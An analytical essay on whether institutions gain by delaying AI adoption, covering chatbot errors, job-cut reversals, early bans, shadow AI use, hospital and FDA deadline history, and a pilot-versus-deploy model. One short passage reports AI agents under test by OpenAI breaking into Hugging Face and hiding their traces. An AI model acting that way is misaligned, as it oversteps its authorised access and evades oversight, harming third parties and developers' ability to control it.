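After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved passengers. The chatbot replied that customers who had already travelled could claim the reduction within 90 days of the ticket's issue, but the airline's policy did not allow claims after travel. Moffatt paid C$1,630.36 for flights that would have cost C$979.48 at the lower rate.

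In *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), the airline argued that it was not liable for what its chatbot had told a customer. An adjudicator at British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal, a small-claims body, rejected that as "a remarkable submission" and ordered Air Canada to pay C$812.02, including C$650.88 in damages. The chatbot probably did not use generative AI, although people often cite the case as an early failure of the technology. The customer's chat took place 19 days before OpenAI released ChatGPT, and the airline never told the tribunal what kind of chatbot it used.

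An airline without a chatbot at the time avoided the small bill and the great deal of bad publicity that Air Canada faced. But organisations that launched chatbots later made much the same mistake. New York City opened an AI chatbot for business owners in October 2023, and the following March the news site The Markup found that it was telling employers they could take a share of their workers' tips, which is illegal. In April 2025, more than a year after the Air Canada ruling, a support bot for the coding tool Cursor invented a rule that each subscription worked on only one device, and some customers cancelled. Cursor's maker is an AI company, so unfamiliarity with the technology doesn't explain the mistake.

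These cases don't show how often chatbots fail. Thousands of organisations run them, and nobody counts the wrong answers that customers never challenge. Few customers would spend a year pursuing C$650, as Moffatt did.

### The bank that took back its job cuts

In July 2025 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia announced that it would cut 45 customer service jobs because a new AI "voice bot" was answering calls. It reversed the decision in August. According to the Finance Sector Union's *CBA backflips on AI cuts, but the threat remains*, staff said that calls were rising, managers were offering overtime, and team leaders were answering phones. The union had taken the dispute to the Fair Work Commission, Australia's workplace tribunal.

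The Commonwealth Bank of Australia (CBA) told Information Age, a magazine of the Australian Computer Society, that the bank's assessment "did not adequately consider all relevant business considerations" (*CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts, admits error*). It apologised and let the 45 workers choose between staying, moving within the bank and taking redundancy.

The bank's own figure should have raised doubts. It had claimed that the bot reduced calls by 2,000 a week, according to Digital Watch's *CBA reverses AI-driven job cuts after union pressure*, or about 44 for each of the 45 jobs. In a 38-hour week, the saving would have matched 45 jobs only if a typical call took about 50 minutes of staff time. The bank may have had other reasons for the cuts, but if the bot was the reason, the bank miscalculated whether or not calls were rising.

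The bank could also have learned from Klarna, a Swedish payments company that had replaced customer service staff with AI chatbots and had begun hiring people again by the spring of 2025. Information Age's *Companies now rehiring jobs they cut for AI* (2026) reports that other employers have since found human judgement still essential in many roles.

An institution that waits gets a newer model that is less likely to invent a refund policy. But a better model doesn't prevent mistakes like the one at the Commonwealth Bank, where managers misjudged how much work remained. A bank that installs a much better bot in 2027 can make the same mistake, perhaps more easily because the bot will be more impressive.

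The bank is still expanding its use of AI after the reversal. iTnews' *CBA to take AI orchestration agent beyond its retail bank* describes the extension of an AI agent that directs customers to the right support.

Bank of America has held back in a different way, by refusing AI for particular uses. Hari Gopalkrishnan, its chief technology and information officer, said the bank decides against AI "plenty of times" because a mobile app or a fixed rule does the job (Lichtenberg, 2026, *AI in regulated industries*). The bank reviews every AI project for 16 kinds of risk and is in no hurry to let AI agents act without a person checking. But it is hardly a slow adopter, with about 140 AI uses and plans to double its AI budget next year. No failure like the Commonwealth Bank's has become public there, which is mildly encouraging, but banks don't publish their near misses.

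### What became of the early bans

New York City's school system blocked ChatGPT on its devices and networks in January 2023, weeks after the product appeared, but pupils could still use it on their phones and at home. In May the schools chancellor, David Banks, lifted the ban and said fear had led the system to overlook the tool's potential. Researchers seem never to have checked whether pupils cheated less or learned more during those four months. The one-year moratorium the city announced in September 2026 is its second attempt at holding back. It includes pilots, while the first ban covered only ChatGPT and had no plan for learning anything from it.

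At the end of March 2023, Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' personal data, citing a data leak and the lack of any age check, and OpenAI blocked access to ChatGPT from Italy. The economists David Kreitmeir and Paul Raschky, at Monash University, compared the hourly output of more than 8,000 programmers in Italy and other European countries on the code-sharing site GitHub. Italian output fell by about half in the first two working days after the ban and then recovered. Over the same period, Italians searched more for tools that get around internet blocks and made more use of Tor, a network that hides a user's location. Part of the recovery presumably came from programmers regaining access to ChatGPT this way.

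In a later paper with data on more than 36,000 programmers, the two economists found that less experienced programmers in Italy produced more and better code during the ban, while experienced ones became less productive at routine tasks. Beginners may have been accepting bad suggestions from the tool. If so, the ban briefly protected them from harm caused by using it, but harmed experienced programmers by taking it away. The ban lasted only about four weeks, so it can't show what a year without the tool would do.

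OpenAI restored access to ChatGPT in Italy on April 28, 2023, after adding an age check for Italian users and a form that let Europeans object to the use of their data for training. These changes are among the most useful results of the early bans. A single school or bank could not have obtained them alone, because it has little influence over a supplier of that size. Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in December 2024, and OpenAI appealed. In 2026, ChatGPT is available in Italy as it is elsewhere in Europe.

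Some firms also banned generative AI tools. Samsung let engineers in its chip division use ChatGPT in the spring of 2023, and within weeks some had pasted in confidential source code. The company then barred such tools from its devices, but the ban could not retrieve the leaked code.

### Staff who don't say

How well a ban protects an institution depends largely on how many of its staff obey it. In the broadest survey, the University of Melbourne and the consultancy KPMG questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries around the start of 2025. Of the employees who used AI at work, 57% said they had hidden it and presented AI's output as their own. Almost half said they had broken their employer's rules, for instance by putting company information into public tools.

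In a survey of about 2,000 British employees that Microsoft reported in October 2025, 71% had used AI tools at work that their employer had not approved, and 28% of those users said one reason was that their employer offered no approved tool. Wolters Kluwer, a publisher that sells information services to hospitals, released a survey of just over 500 American health workers and managers in January 2026. About 40% had come across unapproved AI tools at work and nearly 20% had used one.

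None of these figures is a reliable national rate. Most respondents come from online panels, whose members are more comfortable with technology than the average worker, which inflates the numbers. People who hide AI use from their manager may also hide it from a pollster, which would lower them. Microsoft has a commercial interest because it sells an approved alternative. The questions are also vague, since "unapproved" use includes both a nurse rewording an email and one entering a patient's history.

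Records of what people do are better evidence than surveys. Netskope, a security company that monitors its customers' network traffic, reported in January 2026 that the share of generative AI users with personal accounts had fallen from 78% to 47% in a year, while the share with accounts managed by their employer had risen from 25% to 62%. Cases of staff sending sensitive data against the rules doubled, but the number of prompts rose about sixfold, so violations per prompt fell by roughly two-thirds. These changes fit the idea that approved tools draw people away from unapproved ones, but they don't prove it, because the products, the monitoring and the users' experience all changed in the same year. Nearly half of the users also still had a personal account.

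IBM's 2025 study of 600 organisations that had suffered a data breach comes closest to comparing institutions. One in five had a breach that involved unsanctioned AI. The average breach cost $4.44 million overall, and breaches cost about $670,000 more on average at organisations with a lot of unsanctioned use than at those with little or none. Organisations with a lot of unsanctioned use probably had looser security in other ways, so AI may not have caused the whole difference. Because every organisation in the study had been breached, the figures can't show whether unsanctioned use makes a breach more likely. IBM also did not examine whether organisations that banned AI had more unsanctioned use.

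A calculation with invented inputs shows why that missing number matters. Suppose an office of 100 people has an approved tool, which 70 of them use, while 10 use personal accounts instead. Suppose also that each person using the approved tool adds 1 unit of risk a year, and each person using a personal account adds 5, because nobody supervises that use and the data may leave the organisation for good.

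| | People using the approved tool | People using personal accounts | Units of risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approved tool available | 70 | 10 | 120 |
| Ban that most staff obey | 0 | 15 | 75 |
| Ban that many staff ignore | 0 | 30 | 150 |

The ban that many staff ignore raises the risk by a quarter, even though it cuts the number of users from 80 to 30. With these inputs, a ban reduces risk only if fewer than 24 people ignore it. If a personal account were only twice as risky as the approved tool, the ban would reduce risk in both cases. Institutions therefore need to know how many of their staff would keep using AI in secret, but few have tried to find out. Asking staff anonymously before deciding would take almost no effort.

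### Attacks on institutions that use no AI

In early 2024 an employee in the Hong Kong office of the engineering firm Arup transferred about HK$200 million (US$25 million) to fraudsters after a video call with AI-generated fakes of senior colleagues. Arup's own policy on AI made no difference to the call, but a rule that someone must confirm large payments through a separate channel might have stopped the transfer.

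In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan accept that slow adoption does not protect institutions from attackers who use AI, because an attacker "does not need to go through the slow process of organizational adoption". They were replying to Derek Thompson, who had accepted their view of the economy but not of the risks in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate* (2026). Kapoor and Narayanan rely on slow adoption in their argument about jobs, but their argument about attacks depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. They name schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies as poorly defended and at real risk, and most of these are cautious institutions that the speed-limit argument is supposed to protect.

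AI has made it easier to find flaws in software, which helps both attackers and defenders. In April 2026 Anthropic held back its Claude Mythos model from general release because of its hacking ability. The company gave selected organisations, including Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, access through Project Glasswing so that they could repair their software before attackers had anything similar. A small hospital that has never used AI also benefits if it installs Microsoft's repairs on its Windows computers. Specialised medical or school software gets less of this help. Kapoor and Narayanan call such head starts important but insufficient, because models that anyone can download are only months behind the best closed ones.

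A software patch protects only those who install it, and publishing it shows attackers where the flaw was. Consider a hypothetical school district that updates its computers once a month, so each patch waits up to 30 days. If criminals need 40 days to turn a published patch into an attack, the district always installs it in time. If AI cuts that to 5 days, the district is open to attack for about 10 days on average for each serious flaw, even though its own practices haven't changed. Updating every week would shorten that to about seven hours. In this example, an institution that avoids AI can still greatly reduce the harm by installing patches sooner.

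Hurrying can also cause harm. The Associated Press reported in November 2026 that the US director of national intelligence had blamed a National Security Agency outage on the rush to patch flaws that AI had found. Gopalkrishnan of Bank of America said at Fortune's conference that patching matters whether or not a company uses AI.

AI agents can also do damage that nobody ordered. In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they were too confident that AI companies would take basic precautions and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They still think their framework has mostly held up, since the agents did little serious harm and hid their traces badly. For a hospital or a school, though, the concession matters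 more than the defence, because the original essay located the danger in deployment, where each institution has some say, while these agents did their damage during a developer's tests.

Refusing AI altogether may weaken an institution's cybersecurity. IBM found that organisations that used AI and automation extensively in security had breaches that cost about $1.9 million less. Those organisations are probably also richer and better run, so the true benefit is likely to be smaller. A school board can bar chatbots from classrooms and still let its technicians use AI to look for weaknesses in its network, which a blanket ban would prevent.

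### Essays and job applications

Universities and employers face a less visible form of the same problem, because they judge people by their written work, and those people now use AI whatever the institution decides.

When students submit AI-written work as their own, honest students' grades mean less, and this happens as much in departments that have never used AI as in any other. In a 2025 survey of about 1,000 British undergraduates by the Higher Education Policy Institute, a think tank, 88% had used generative AI for assessed work, up from 53% a year earlier. Peter Scarfe and colleagues at the University of Reading submitted answers written entirely by GPT-4 to the university's own online psychology exams on behalf of 33 invented students. Markers raised no concern about 94% of the submissions, and on average gave them higher grades than those of real students. The exams were unsupervised,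 and markers who had been warned might have done better.

Enforcing a ban can itself cause harm. Many universities bought software that uses AI to estimate whether AI wrote a text. In a 2023 study, Weixin Liang and colleagues at Stanford ran seven of these detectors on 91 essays that non-native speakers had written for an English test. On average, the detectors wrongly flagged 61% of the essays. Detectors have changed since then, but a university that keeps AI out of teaching and then relies on a detector hasn't really held back from AI, and the detector's mistakes harm students who did nothing wrong.

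Economists Anaïs Galdin and Jesse Silbert studied how generative AI affected hiring through cover letters on Freelancer.com, where clients hire people for short jobs. Before generative AI, a letter tailored to the job signalled an able and interested worker, and clients would pay more to hire someone who sent one. Once anyone could produce such a letter in seconds, clients could learn very little from it. Galdin and Silbert estimate that if written applications lost all value as a signal, clients would hire the ablest fifth of workers 19% less often and the least able fifth 14% more often. These figures come from a model of one freelancing website, and a hospital that interviews every nurse would lose less.

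Employers and universities can respond to AI use by applicants and students without adopting AI themselves, through interviews, work samples and supervised exams. These take staff time, which the institution has to pay for because of a technology it chose not to use. An institution that carries on as before loses the information its old methods used to provide.

### Where holding back worked

Institutions avoided harm from their own use of generative AI for as long as they held back. Whether waiting also reduced harm after they adopted AI seems to depend on who fixes the faults. Hospitals that waited for Epic's revision benefited because the supplier fixed the fault. Organisations that waited before launching chatbots or cutting jobs still had to do their own checking, and several repeated mistakes that newspapers had already reported, much as lawyers kept citing invented cases in court filings.

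Properly comparing institutions that use AI with those that have held back may soon be impossible in some sectors, because hardly any are still waiting. *Banks Embrace AI but Lag on Governance* (Noto, 2026) reports that in an October 2026 survey of 300 bank executives, 99% said their bank used AI in making decisions. That leaves about three banks to compare with the rest. The software companies SAS and Microsoft paid for the survey, which counted older kinds of AI as well as generative AI. Only 18% of the executives said their bank had a working system for overseeing its AI, and 42% of banks had no way to shut down a misbehaving model. Comparing those 18%, about 54 banks, with the others would be more useful now than looking for banks that have abstained, but it would require a count of AI errors at each bank, which nobody outside the banks has.

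Holding back did little to prevent unsanctioned use and nothing to prevent attacks or AI-written essays and job applications. The useful precautions against these were ordinary ones, such as updating software promptly, requiring a second check on large payments and supervising exams, which an institution can take however quickly it adopts AI.

Teachers worry most that years of relying on AI will weaken people's ability to think and write, and this is the harm we know least about. Nobody measured it during New York City's first ban. The city's new pilots will include high school classes that use AI and classes that don't, so the city could measure the effect this time if both groups take the same test without AI.

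## Does waiting lead to hurried adoption later?

Most institutions that hold back from AI expect to use it eventually. If they then have to hurry, they may lose whatever they gained by waiting. Many people who worry about this also think AI is dangerous, so their concern differs from executives' fear of losing customers.

*The AI Adoption Gap*, a 2025 essay about the US federal government, makes the fullest case that waiting can lead to hurried adoption later. Forethought, a nonprofit that studies how to prepare for advanced AI, published it.

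### From a slow start to a late rush

Forethought's essay cites signs that federal agencies are adopting AI more slowly than companies. Between 2017 and 2023, AI jobs rose from 0.5% to 2% of private-sector job advertisements but stayed near 0.25% in the public sector. Forethought expects the gap to widen because its causes are long-standing and hard to fix. Agencies pay technical staff less than companies do, buy software slowly, run outdated computer systems and keep data in forms that AI can't easily use. Officials who try something new risk blame if it fails and get little reward if it works.

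Meanwhile the pressure to automate grows. Eventually a crisis or a sudden change in a president's priorities forces agencies that have barely used AI to adopt a lot of it at once, and they cut corners on testing and security. The tools are more capable by then, so a badly supervised one can do more damage, and if fewer companies sell the best models, agencies have less bargaining power. An agency that had started earlier would have its own experts and some experience of what goes wrong.

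If institutions never rush to adopt AI, Forethought fears a worse outcome, the collapse of state capacity (a government's ability to carry out its decisions). Officials who can't follow what AI companies are doing can't oversee them, and may respond too slowly to emergencies that AI speeds up.

Forethought warns that if agencies adopt AI hastily, they could put unsafe systems into use, or outsiders could exploit government systems. It recommends measures that help with both speed and safety, such as hiring technical staff and simplifying purchasing. It also suggests preparing emergency teams of AI experts who could join the government in a crisis.

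A later rush counts against slow adoption only if waiting makes it more likely and it does more harm than the extra time prevents. Forethought's essay gives reasons for both claims but no measurements. One online reader complained that the essay offered only speculation to support its claim that gradual adoption is safer than a rapid scale-up. Lizka Vaintrob, who wrote it, replied that more analysis would be welcome but that this was one of her more confident claims.

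The same reader thought that a government dependent on AI would be reluctant to restrict the companies that supply it. According to the essay, Microsoft supplies about 85% of the US government's office software, which makes it hard to replace even after repeated hacks. Vaintrob answered that companies would have more influence over a government with no expertise of its own, or with only one supplier. That is a good reason to hire experts but a weaker reason to use AI in daily work, and an agency can hire experts without using much AI.

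Another reader doubted that help prepared outside government would be useful in a crisis, because officials would still have to approve the new system, buy it and train staff to use it, which might take as long as building their own. This seems right for software, but it applies less to the emergency teams if the experts get security clearances in advance.

### Health records under a deadline

American hospitals went through something like Forethought's sequence. *Value of the Electronic Medical Record for Hospital Care* describes a failed 1991 proposal to introduce electronic records nationwide within a decade. By a strict definition, fewer than one in ten hospitals had at least a basic system in 2008. In February 2009, during the financial crisis, Congress passed the HITECH Act as part of its economic stimulus. The government offered about $30 billion in subsidies and aimed for every American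 to have an electronic record by 2014. Hospitals could claim payments from 2011 if they put the records to "meaningful use", and those that didn't would later lose some Medicare income. By 2014 about three-quarters had at least a basic system.

Lin, Jha and Adler-Milstein (2018), in *Electronic Health Records Associated With Lower Hospital Mortality*, tracked patients' death rates from 2008 to 2013 and counted the functions in each hospital's electronic records, such as ordering drugs or viewing test results. For each function a hospital already had at the start, its 30-day death rate was 0.11 percentage points higher. This difference shrank by 0.09 points a year as the functions matured, so it would disappear in a little over a year. Each function added during the study was associated with a fall in the death rate of 0.21 points a year.

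UCSF's news release *Hospital Quality Improves Over Time with EHRs, Study Finds* (2018) misprints the first figure as 0.011. It reports that the study covered 3,249 hospitals and patients aged 65 and over with any of 15 common conditions.

The 0.11 doesn't reflect a rush to adopt under the subsidies, because hospitals had installed those functions before the subsidies began. Large and teaching hospitals were ahead in adoption in 2008, and their patients may have been sicker in ways that the researchers couldn't fully adjust for. The functions that hospitals added under the subsidies and deadlines were associated with the biggest improvement, the opposite of what we would expect if rushing had caused harm.

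The improvement is suspiciously large, though. It implies that a hospital that added five functions would cut its death rate by about one percentage point every year. McCullough, Parente and Town (2013), in *Health Information Technology and Patient Outcomes*, found a far smaller improvement in Medicare patients from 2002 to 2007, before the deadlines. They compared each hospital before and after it adopted both electronic records and computerised ordering. Patients of average severity did no better afterwards, but the sickest did. Across the conditions that computers could plausibly affect, deaths within 60 days fell by about 0.2 percentage points. As a check, they looked at heart attacks, which staff treat quickly without consulting a computer, and found no effect.

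Lin and her colleagues probably measured the effects of other changes too. The gains came mostly from small and non-teaching hospitals, where the researchers think the new records may have prompted wider efforts to improve care.

A later national study of 1,246 hospitals found no substantial difference in deaths or readmissions based on how long a hospital had used electronic records. Hospitals with electronic records improved more on 5 of 11 measures of whether staff followed recommended steps. *Effect of electronic records on mortality among patients*, a review of this research, reports that more mature systems were generally associated with better outcomes and treats the national study as an exception.

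*The effect of electronic medical record adoption on outcomes in US hospitals* (Lee, Kuo and Goodwin, 2013) found a 30-day death rate 0.18% lower at 708 hospitals that had adopted records before the subsidies. The studies from before and after 2009 report small benefits or none, apart from the larger figure in Lin's study. None shows that the deadline caused enough deaths to be visible in national death rates. But none compares hospitals that rushed with hospitals that prepared, and death rates would not measure exhaustion among doctors or near misses.

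Because the software was improving, McCullough and his co-authors also tested whether hospitals that adopted later did better. They found no evidence of this. Six years may be too short to show such a gain, but a hospital that waited from 2002 to 2007 for better software seems to have gained little for its average patient.

The worst known result of a rushed introduction came from an early adopter. The Children's Hospital of Pittsburgh moved all its drug orders onto computers in six days in October 2002, a year when McCullough and colleagues estimate that about 1% of hospitals had computerised ordering. Yong Han and colleagues reported in 2005 that the death rate among children arriving from other hospitals then rose from 2.8% (39 of 1,394) to 6.6% (36 of 548). Staff could no longer order drugs until a child had arrived and someone had registered the admission. When the children's hospital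 in Seattle introduced the same product about a year later, deaths in its intensive care unit did not rise. The studies of both hospitals only compared the periods before and after the introduction, so other changes may have contributed to the results.

Slow adoption helped cause the HITECH rush by giving Congress a reason to pay for faster adoption. But Congress acted when it did because of a recession, and most hospitals had been slow because they lacked money, not because they chose to wait.

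### Drug reviews with a date attached

In the United States, complaints about drug lag, the late arrival of new medicines, led to a 1992 law that let the FDA charge drug companies fees to hire more reviewers. In return, the agency promised to decide most applications within 12 months, and later within 10, or six for the most important drugs. Average review times fell from 33 months in 1991 to 19 in 2001.

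In 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn asked whether drugs that the FDA approved just before its deadline were less safe. They counted a drug as having a severe problem if it later left the market for safety reasons or got a "black box" warning, the FDA's strongest. In the original results, reported in KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress*, 14% of the 97 drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline had such a problem, against 3% of the other 216.

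The FDA disputed the data. Janet Woodcock, who ran its drug evaluation, called the deadlines "guidelines" and said the agency wouldn't approve a drug that wasn't ready. Fierce Pharma's *On-deadline drug data disputed* reports that the agency could not reproduce the figures. Another official pointed out that the vast majority of new drugs win approval at or just before the deadline, according to the article. The FDA also found more withdrawals among those drugs in its own numbers, but Fierce Pharma reports that the difference was not statistically significant.

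Carpenter admitted missing four or five black box warnings and said the FDA's records also lacked some. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* gives the corrected rates as 15% of 88 drugs near the deadline and 5% of 226 others. The risk was about three times as high for the first group, down from more than four times before the correction.

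That is about 13 drugs in one group and 11 in the other. If three of the 13 belonged in the other group, the difference would no longer be statistically significant, so disputes over individual warnings and dates matter a great deal.

Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012), in *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, used data for a longer period and again found that approvals piled up before the deadline and that those drugs had more safety problems afterwards. Drawing on records of the FDA's advisory committees, they suggested that officials may have too little time in the last weeks to discuss a drug's risks and decide how to warn doctors. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli, in *Time Enough for Safety*, replied that the data still contained errors and left out obvious differences between drugs. After correcting for these, they found no robust or statistically significant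 link between approval just before the deadline and later safety problems. Nardinelli was the FDA economist who had written to the journal to dispute the 2008 study.

A 2017 study in the medical journal JAMA, *Postmarket Safety Events Among Novel Therapeutics*, gives some support to Carpenter. It covers 222 drugs and biological products that the FDA approved from 2001 to 2010. Those approved near the deadline had later safety events at 1.9 times the rate of the others (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 3.05). Those reviewed in under 200 days had less than half the rate of the rest, so speed alone doesn't seem to be dangerous.

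Selection could explain both results, because reviewers can finish quickly when the evidence is clear, and the drugs still under review near the deadline are more likely to be doubtful. Carpenter conceded that "you can't point to any single case" in which two more months would have made the difference. The deadlines may also have prevented more deaths than they caused by getting good drugs to patients sooner, as Philipson's estimates suggest.

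In this case slowness did lead to a deadline, because patients and companies grew frustrated and Congress acted on their behalf. An agency that chooses to move slowly may not control how long it can do so. Banks face similar pressure from rivals, and school systems face it from parents or a new minister.

### Late and copied

Late adopters can also adopt badly without hurrying. In the late 1980s and early 1990s, many American hospitals adopted total quality management, in which staff keep measuring their work and fixing the causes of faults. James Westphal, Ranjay Gulati and Stephen Shortell studied more than 2,700 of these hospitals in *Customization or Conformity?* (1997).

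Early adopters chose the parts of the method that suited their own problems, while late adopters more often took the standard version. Hospitals that kept closer to the standard gained less efficiency but won more approval from outsiders such as inspection bodies. Contacts with other hospitals helped early adopters adapt the method, but later mainly spread the standard version.

In the French cotton mills, by contrast, latecomers did well by copying a standard layout. A good layout works in almost any mill, but quality management works only if staff find out what goes wrong in their own wards. A hospital also doesn't go bankrupt for adopting quality management in name only, as a mill did for a bad layout.

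An institution can safely copy another's AI contract terms or security settings, but it can't learn from others which of its own tasks a chatbot gets wrong. A school that waits three years and then adopts a neighbouring district's AI policy word for word gets a respectable policy, but may have learned nothing about its own pupils.

The hospital study doesn't prove that adopting late caused the copying. Hospitals that cared little about quality management probably adopted it late for that reason, and probably would have adopted it half-heartedly at any time.

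### The US government in a hurry

In January 2025, a few months before Forethought published its essay, a new administration set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which Elon Musk led for its first four months. DOGE promised to modernise federal technology and eliminate waste, and its plans included using AI.

Brookings' *How DOGE’s modernization mission may have inadvertently undermined federal AI adoption* (2026) argues that the hurry set agencies back. About a quarter of the government's advertisements for AI specialists since 2016 had appeared from 2024 onward, so many of the people hired were still on probation, and therefore easiest to dismiss, when mass dismissals began in February 2025. The administration also closed 18F, a small team that built digital services for other agencies. DOGE presented AI as a way to cut jobs, which gave employees who might have welcomed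 it a reason to obstruct it. Several courts found that people working for DOGE had obtained private data without showing a legitimate need, which may make agencies warier of sharing data.

Brookings relies partly on interviews with current and former federal technologists, and nobody can observe how adoption would have gone without DOGE. Staff losses are easier to document than a loss of trust.

Federal agencies reported 710 uses of AI in 2023 and more than 3,600 in 2025, according to Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026). The count rose 69% in the last year of that period. Some of the growth reflects clearer instructions on what to report, and the count leaves out the Defense Department and DOGE's own projects. Five large agencies account for more than half of the total.

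The evidence is mixed on whether this was a rush. Nearly 60% of the projects whose stage agencies reported were still in a pilot or not yet in use, which suggests some care. But agencies must explain how they test and monitor "high-impact" uses, those that serve as the main basis for important decisions about people. More than 85% of the high-impact uses already in operation lacked some of that information. Outsiders can't tell whether the safeguards themselves are missing or just the information about them.

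Earlier slowness seems to have played only a small part in DOGE's haste. Three administrations in a row had made AI adoption a priority. DOGE's supporters could point to outdated systems as a reason to hurry, but an election and the aim of cutting staff set the timetable. Forethought's scenario allows for a sudden shift in priorities, but it leaves out that a rush can cause the next delay if the people who understood the technology have gone and the rest have learned to distrust it.

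### South Korea's AI textbooks

South Korea hurried to adopt AI textbooks without having waited first. In 2023 its education ministry announced that schools would use them in mathematics, English and computing from March 2025. The software would adjust exercises to each pupil and show teachers who was struggling. The ministry promoted the textbooks as the first of their kind in the world.

Many parents and teachers signed a petition to stop the plan, and in January 2025 the ministry responded by making the textbooks optional for the first year. About a third of schools signed up. Teachers and pupils complained of factual errors, technical faults and extra work. In August, after one term, the National Assembly reclassified the software from an official textbook to supplementary material, which schools do not have to use and the government does not have to fund. According to the news site Rest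 of World, about half of the roughly 4,000 schools that used it in the first term dropped it in the second.

Kang Kyung-sook, a member of the National Assembly, told Rest of World that a printed textbook normally gets 18 months of development, nine months of official review and six months of preparation in schools. The AI textbooks got 12, three and three months, so the whole process took 18 months instead of 33.

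That pace came from a minister's ambition to be first, not from the suppliers. Publishers spent about 800 billion won (more than $500 million) to meet the ministry's date and then lost most of their market. The reversal was also partly political, because a new president had taken office in June. If the ministry had postponed the textbooks by two years, it could have tried them in a few schools and corrected the errors before pupils across the country used the textbooks.

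Nobody has published a good measurement of what pupils learned from the textbooks, so it is unknown whether they harmed learning. The known failure was in acceptance and preparation.

### What nobody has counted

In these cases the hurry came mostly from legislators, a president or a minister. Earlier slowness gave politicians a reason to set deadlines for the FDA and, less directly, for hospitals. It mattered less in Washington in 2025 and not at all in South Korea. The hospitals had been slow mostly because they lacked money, and the FDA had been slow in regulating other people's products, so neither case shows what happens when an institution chooses to wait before using a technology itself.

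The evidence lacks a study that starts with institutions that chose to wait and counts how many later rushed. Known cases of rushed adoption can't show how often waiting leads to rushing, because hospitals that postponed electronic records and then introduced them calmly didn't make the news, and neither did those that were right to postpone them.

The share of waiting institutions that later rush matters because rushing raises harm only at those institutions. If harm falls 20% a year and every waiting institution rushes, a rush that multiplies harm by about 1.56 cancels the gain from a two-year wait. If only half rush, the multiple would have to be about 2.1 to cancel the average gain, and if a quarter rush, it would have to be 3.25.

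The drug studies give a very rough idea of how much harm rushing might do. With Carpenter's corrected ratio of three, waiting would increase harm on average if more than 28% of the institutions that waited later rushed. With the JAMA study's 1.9, the threshold is about 63%. Reviewing a drug is very different from using a chatbot in a school, so these figures only show how much the answer depends on a share that nobody has measured. They also assume that early adopters never rush, but Pittsburgh and South Korea did. Accounting for early adopters that rush would raise both thresholds.

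A useful study would record each institution's decision to wait, its reasons and its planned adoption date. After adoption, researchers would record how long the institution spent testing the tool and training staff, and whether an outsider had forced the date. They would then count errors at each institution after the same number of years of use. To find out whether waiting causes rushing, they would need the same records from institutions that started early.

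Researchers could start with New York City's school moratorium, which is due to end in autumn 2027. They could record now what the city plans to have ready by then, and later check whether it was ready.

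## Is there a middle course between adopting and waiting?

An institution can postpone the expensive commitment to AI while it runs a pilot, trains some staff, and finds out which of its tasks the tool gets wrong. If a minister or a rival then forces it to commit early, it at least has people who know what to check. This works only if the pilot can reveal the harm that matters and somebody acts on the result.

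### Deploying, piloting and waiting compared

Tewari, the venture capital investor who modelled how much of later progress an installed system can absorb, considers a firm making decisions over two periods. The firm can deploy AI fully now, run a pilot now and decide later, or wait and decide later.

In either period, a firm that uses AI earns A × k × m, where A is how much the task is worth, k is the firm's skill at using AI, and m is the frontier, meaning how good and cheap the best AI on the market is. Skill includes usable data, trained staff and a way of checking the output. Full deployment costs I, which the firm can't recover. The firm knows today's frontier, m₀, but learns the next period's frontier, M, only when that period begins. Money earned in the second period counts δ times as much as money earned in the first.

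A firm that deploys now starts earning at once and gains extra skill d from use. But its system captures only the share ρ of any later improvement in the frontier. With M̄ for the average value of M, deploying is worth

Akm₀ − I + δA(k + d)[m₀ + ρ(M̄ − m₀)]

A firm that waits sees M first and deploys only if that pays, so waiting is worth

δ × average of max(AkM − I, 0)

A pilot costs p and earns nothing now, but it adds ℓ to the firm's skill before the same decision. It is worth

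−p + δ × average of max(A(k + ℓ)M − I, 0)

Suppose A, k and m₀ are all 1, deployment costs 1.5 and δ is 0.9. The next frontier is equally likely to be 1 or 3, so AI either does not improve or becomes three times as useful. Deployment adds 0.2 to the firm's skill, while a pilot costs 0.2 and adds 0.3.

The firm that waits does nothing if AI doesn't improve and gains 3 − 1.5 = 1.5 if it does, which averages 0.75 and is worth 0.675 today. A pilot raises the gain if AI improves to 1.3 × 3 − 1.5 = 2.4, which averages 1.2 and is worth 1.08 today, or 0.88 after paying for the pilot. The firm that deploys now loses 0.5 in the first period and then earns 0.9 × 1.2 × (1 + ρ), for a net value of 0.80 if ρ is 0.2 and 1.12 if ρ is 0.5. The pilot is therefore the best choice until ρ reaches about 0.28, after which deploying now is best.

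The pilot is better than waiting here because it teaches a lot for its price. If it added less than about 0.15 to the firm's skill, waiting would be better. A polished demonstration that teaches staff nothing they can reuse with the next model is therefore a waste of money. The assumption in this example that a pilot teaches more than full use is also debatable. If both added 0.2, deploying would already be better at a ρ of about 0.15.

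Some of the pilot's value comes from being able to stop. A firm that always deployed after its pilot would get 0.79 instead of 0.88, because it would install the system even when AI hadn't improved and the system couldn't earn back its cost. Uncertainty about AI progress makes the option to stop more valuable. If everybody knew that the next frontier would be exactly 2, waiting would be worth only 0.45 and the pilot 0.79, while deploying now would be worth the same as before.

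Tewari assumes the firm knows in advance how much it will learn from a pilot, and he describes his numbers as illustrations. His model leaves out harm and any real competition.

### Adding harm

The example can be extended to include harm, though Tewari's paper does not do this. Suppose that deploying now causes harm in the first period that a pilot would avoid, and that harm in the second period is the same whatever the firm did earlier. When ρ is 0.5, deploying beats the pilot by 0.24, or about a quarter of what the system earns in its first period, so any early harm worth more than that makes the pilot the best choice again. If the harm is worth more than about 0.45, even waiting is better than deploying.

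| Choice | ρ = 0.2, no harm | ρ = 0.5, no harm | ρ = 0.5, early harm of 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deploy now | 0.80 | 1.12 | 0.72 |
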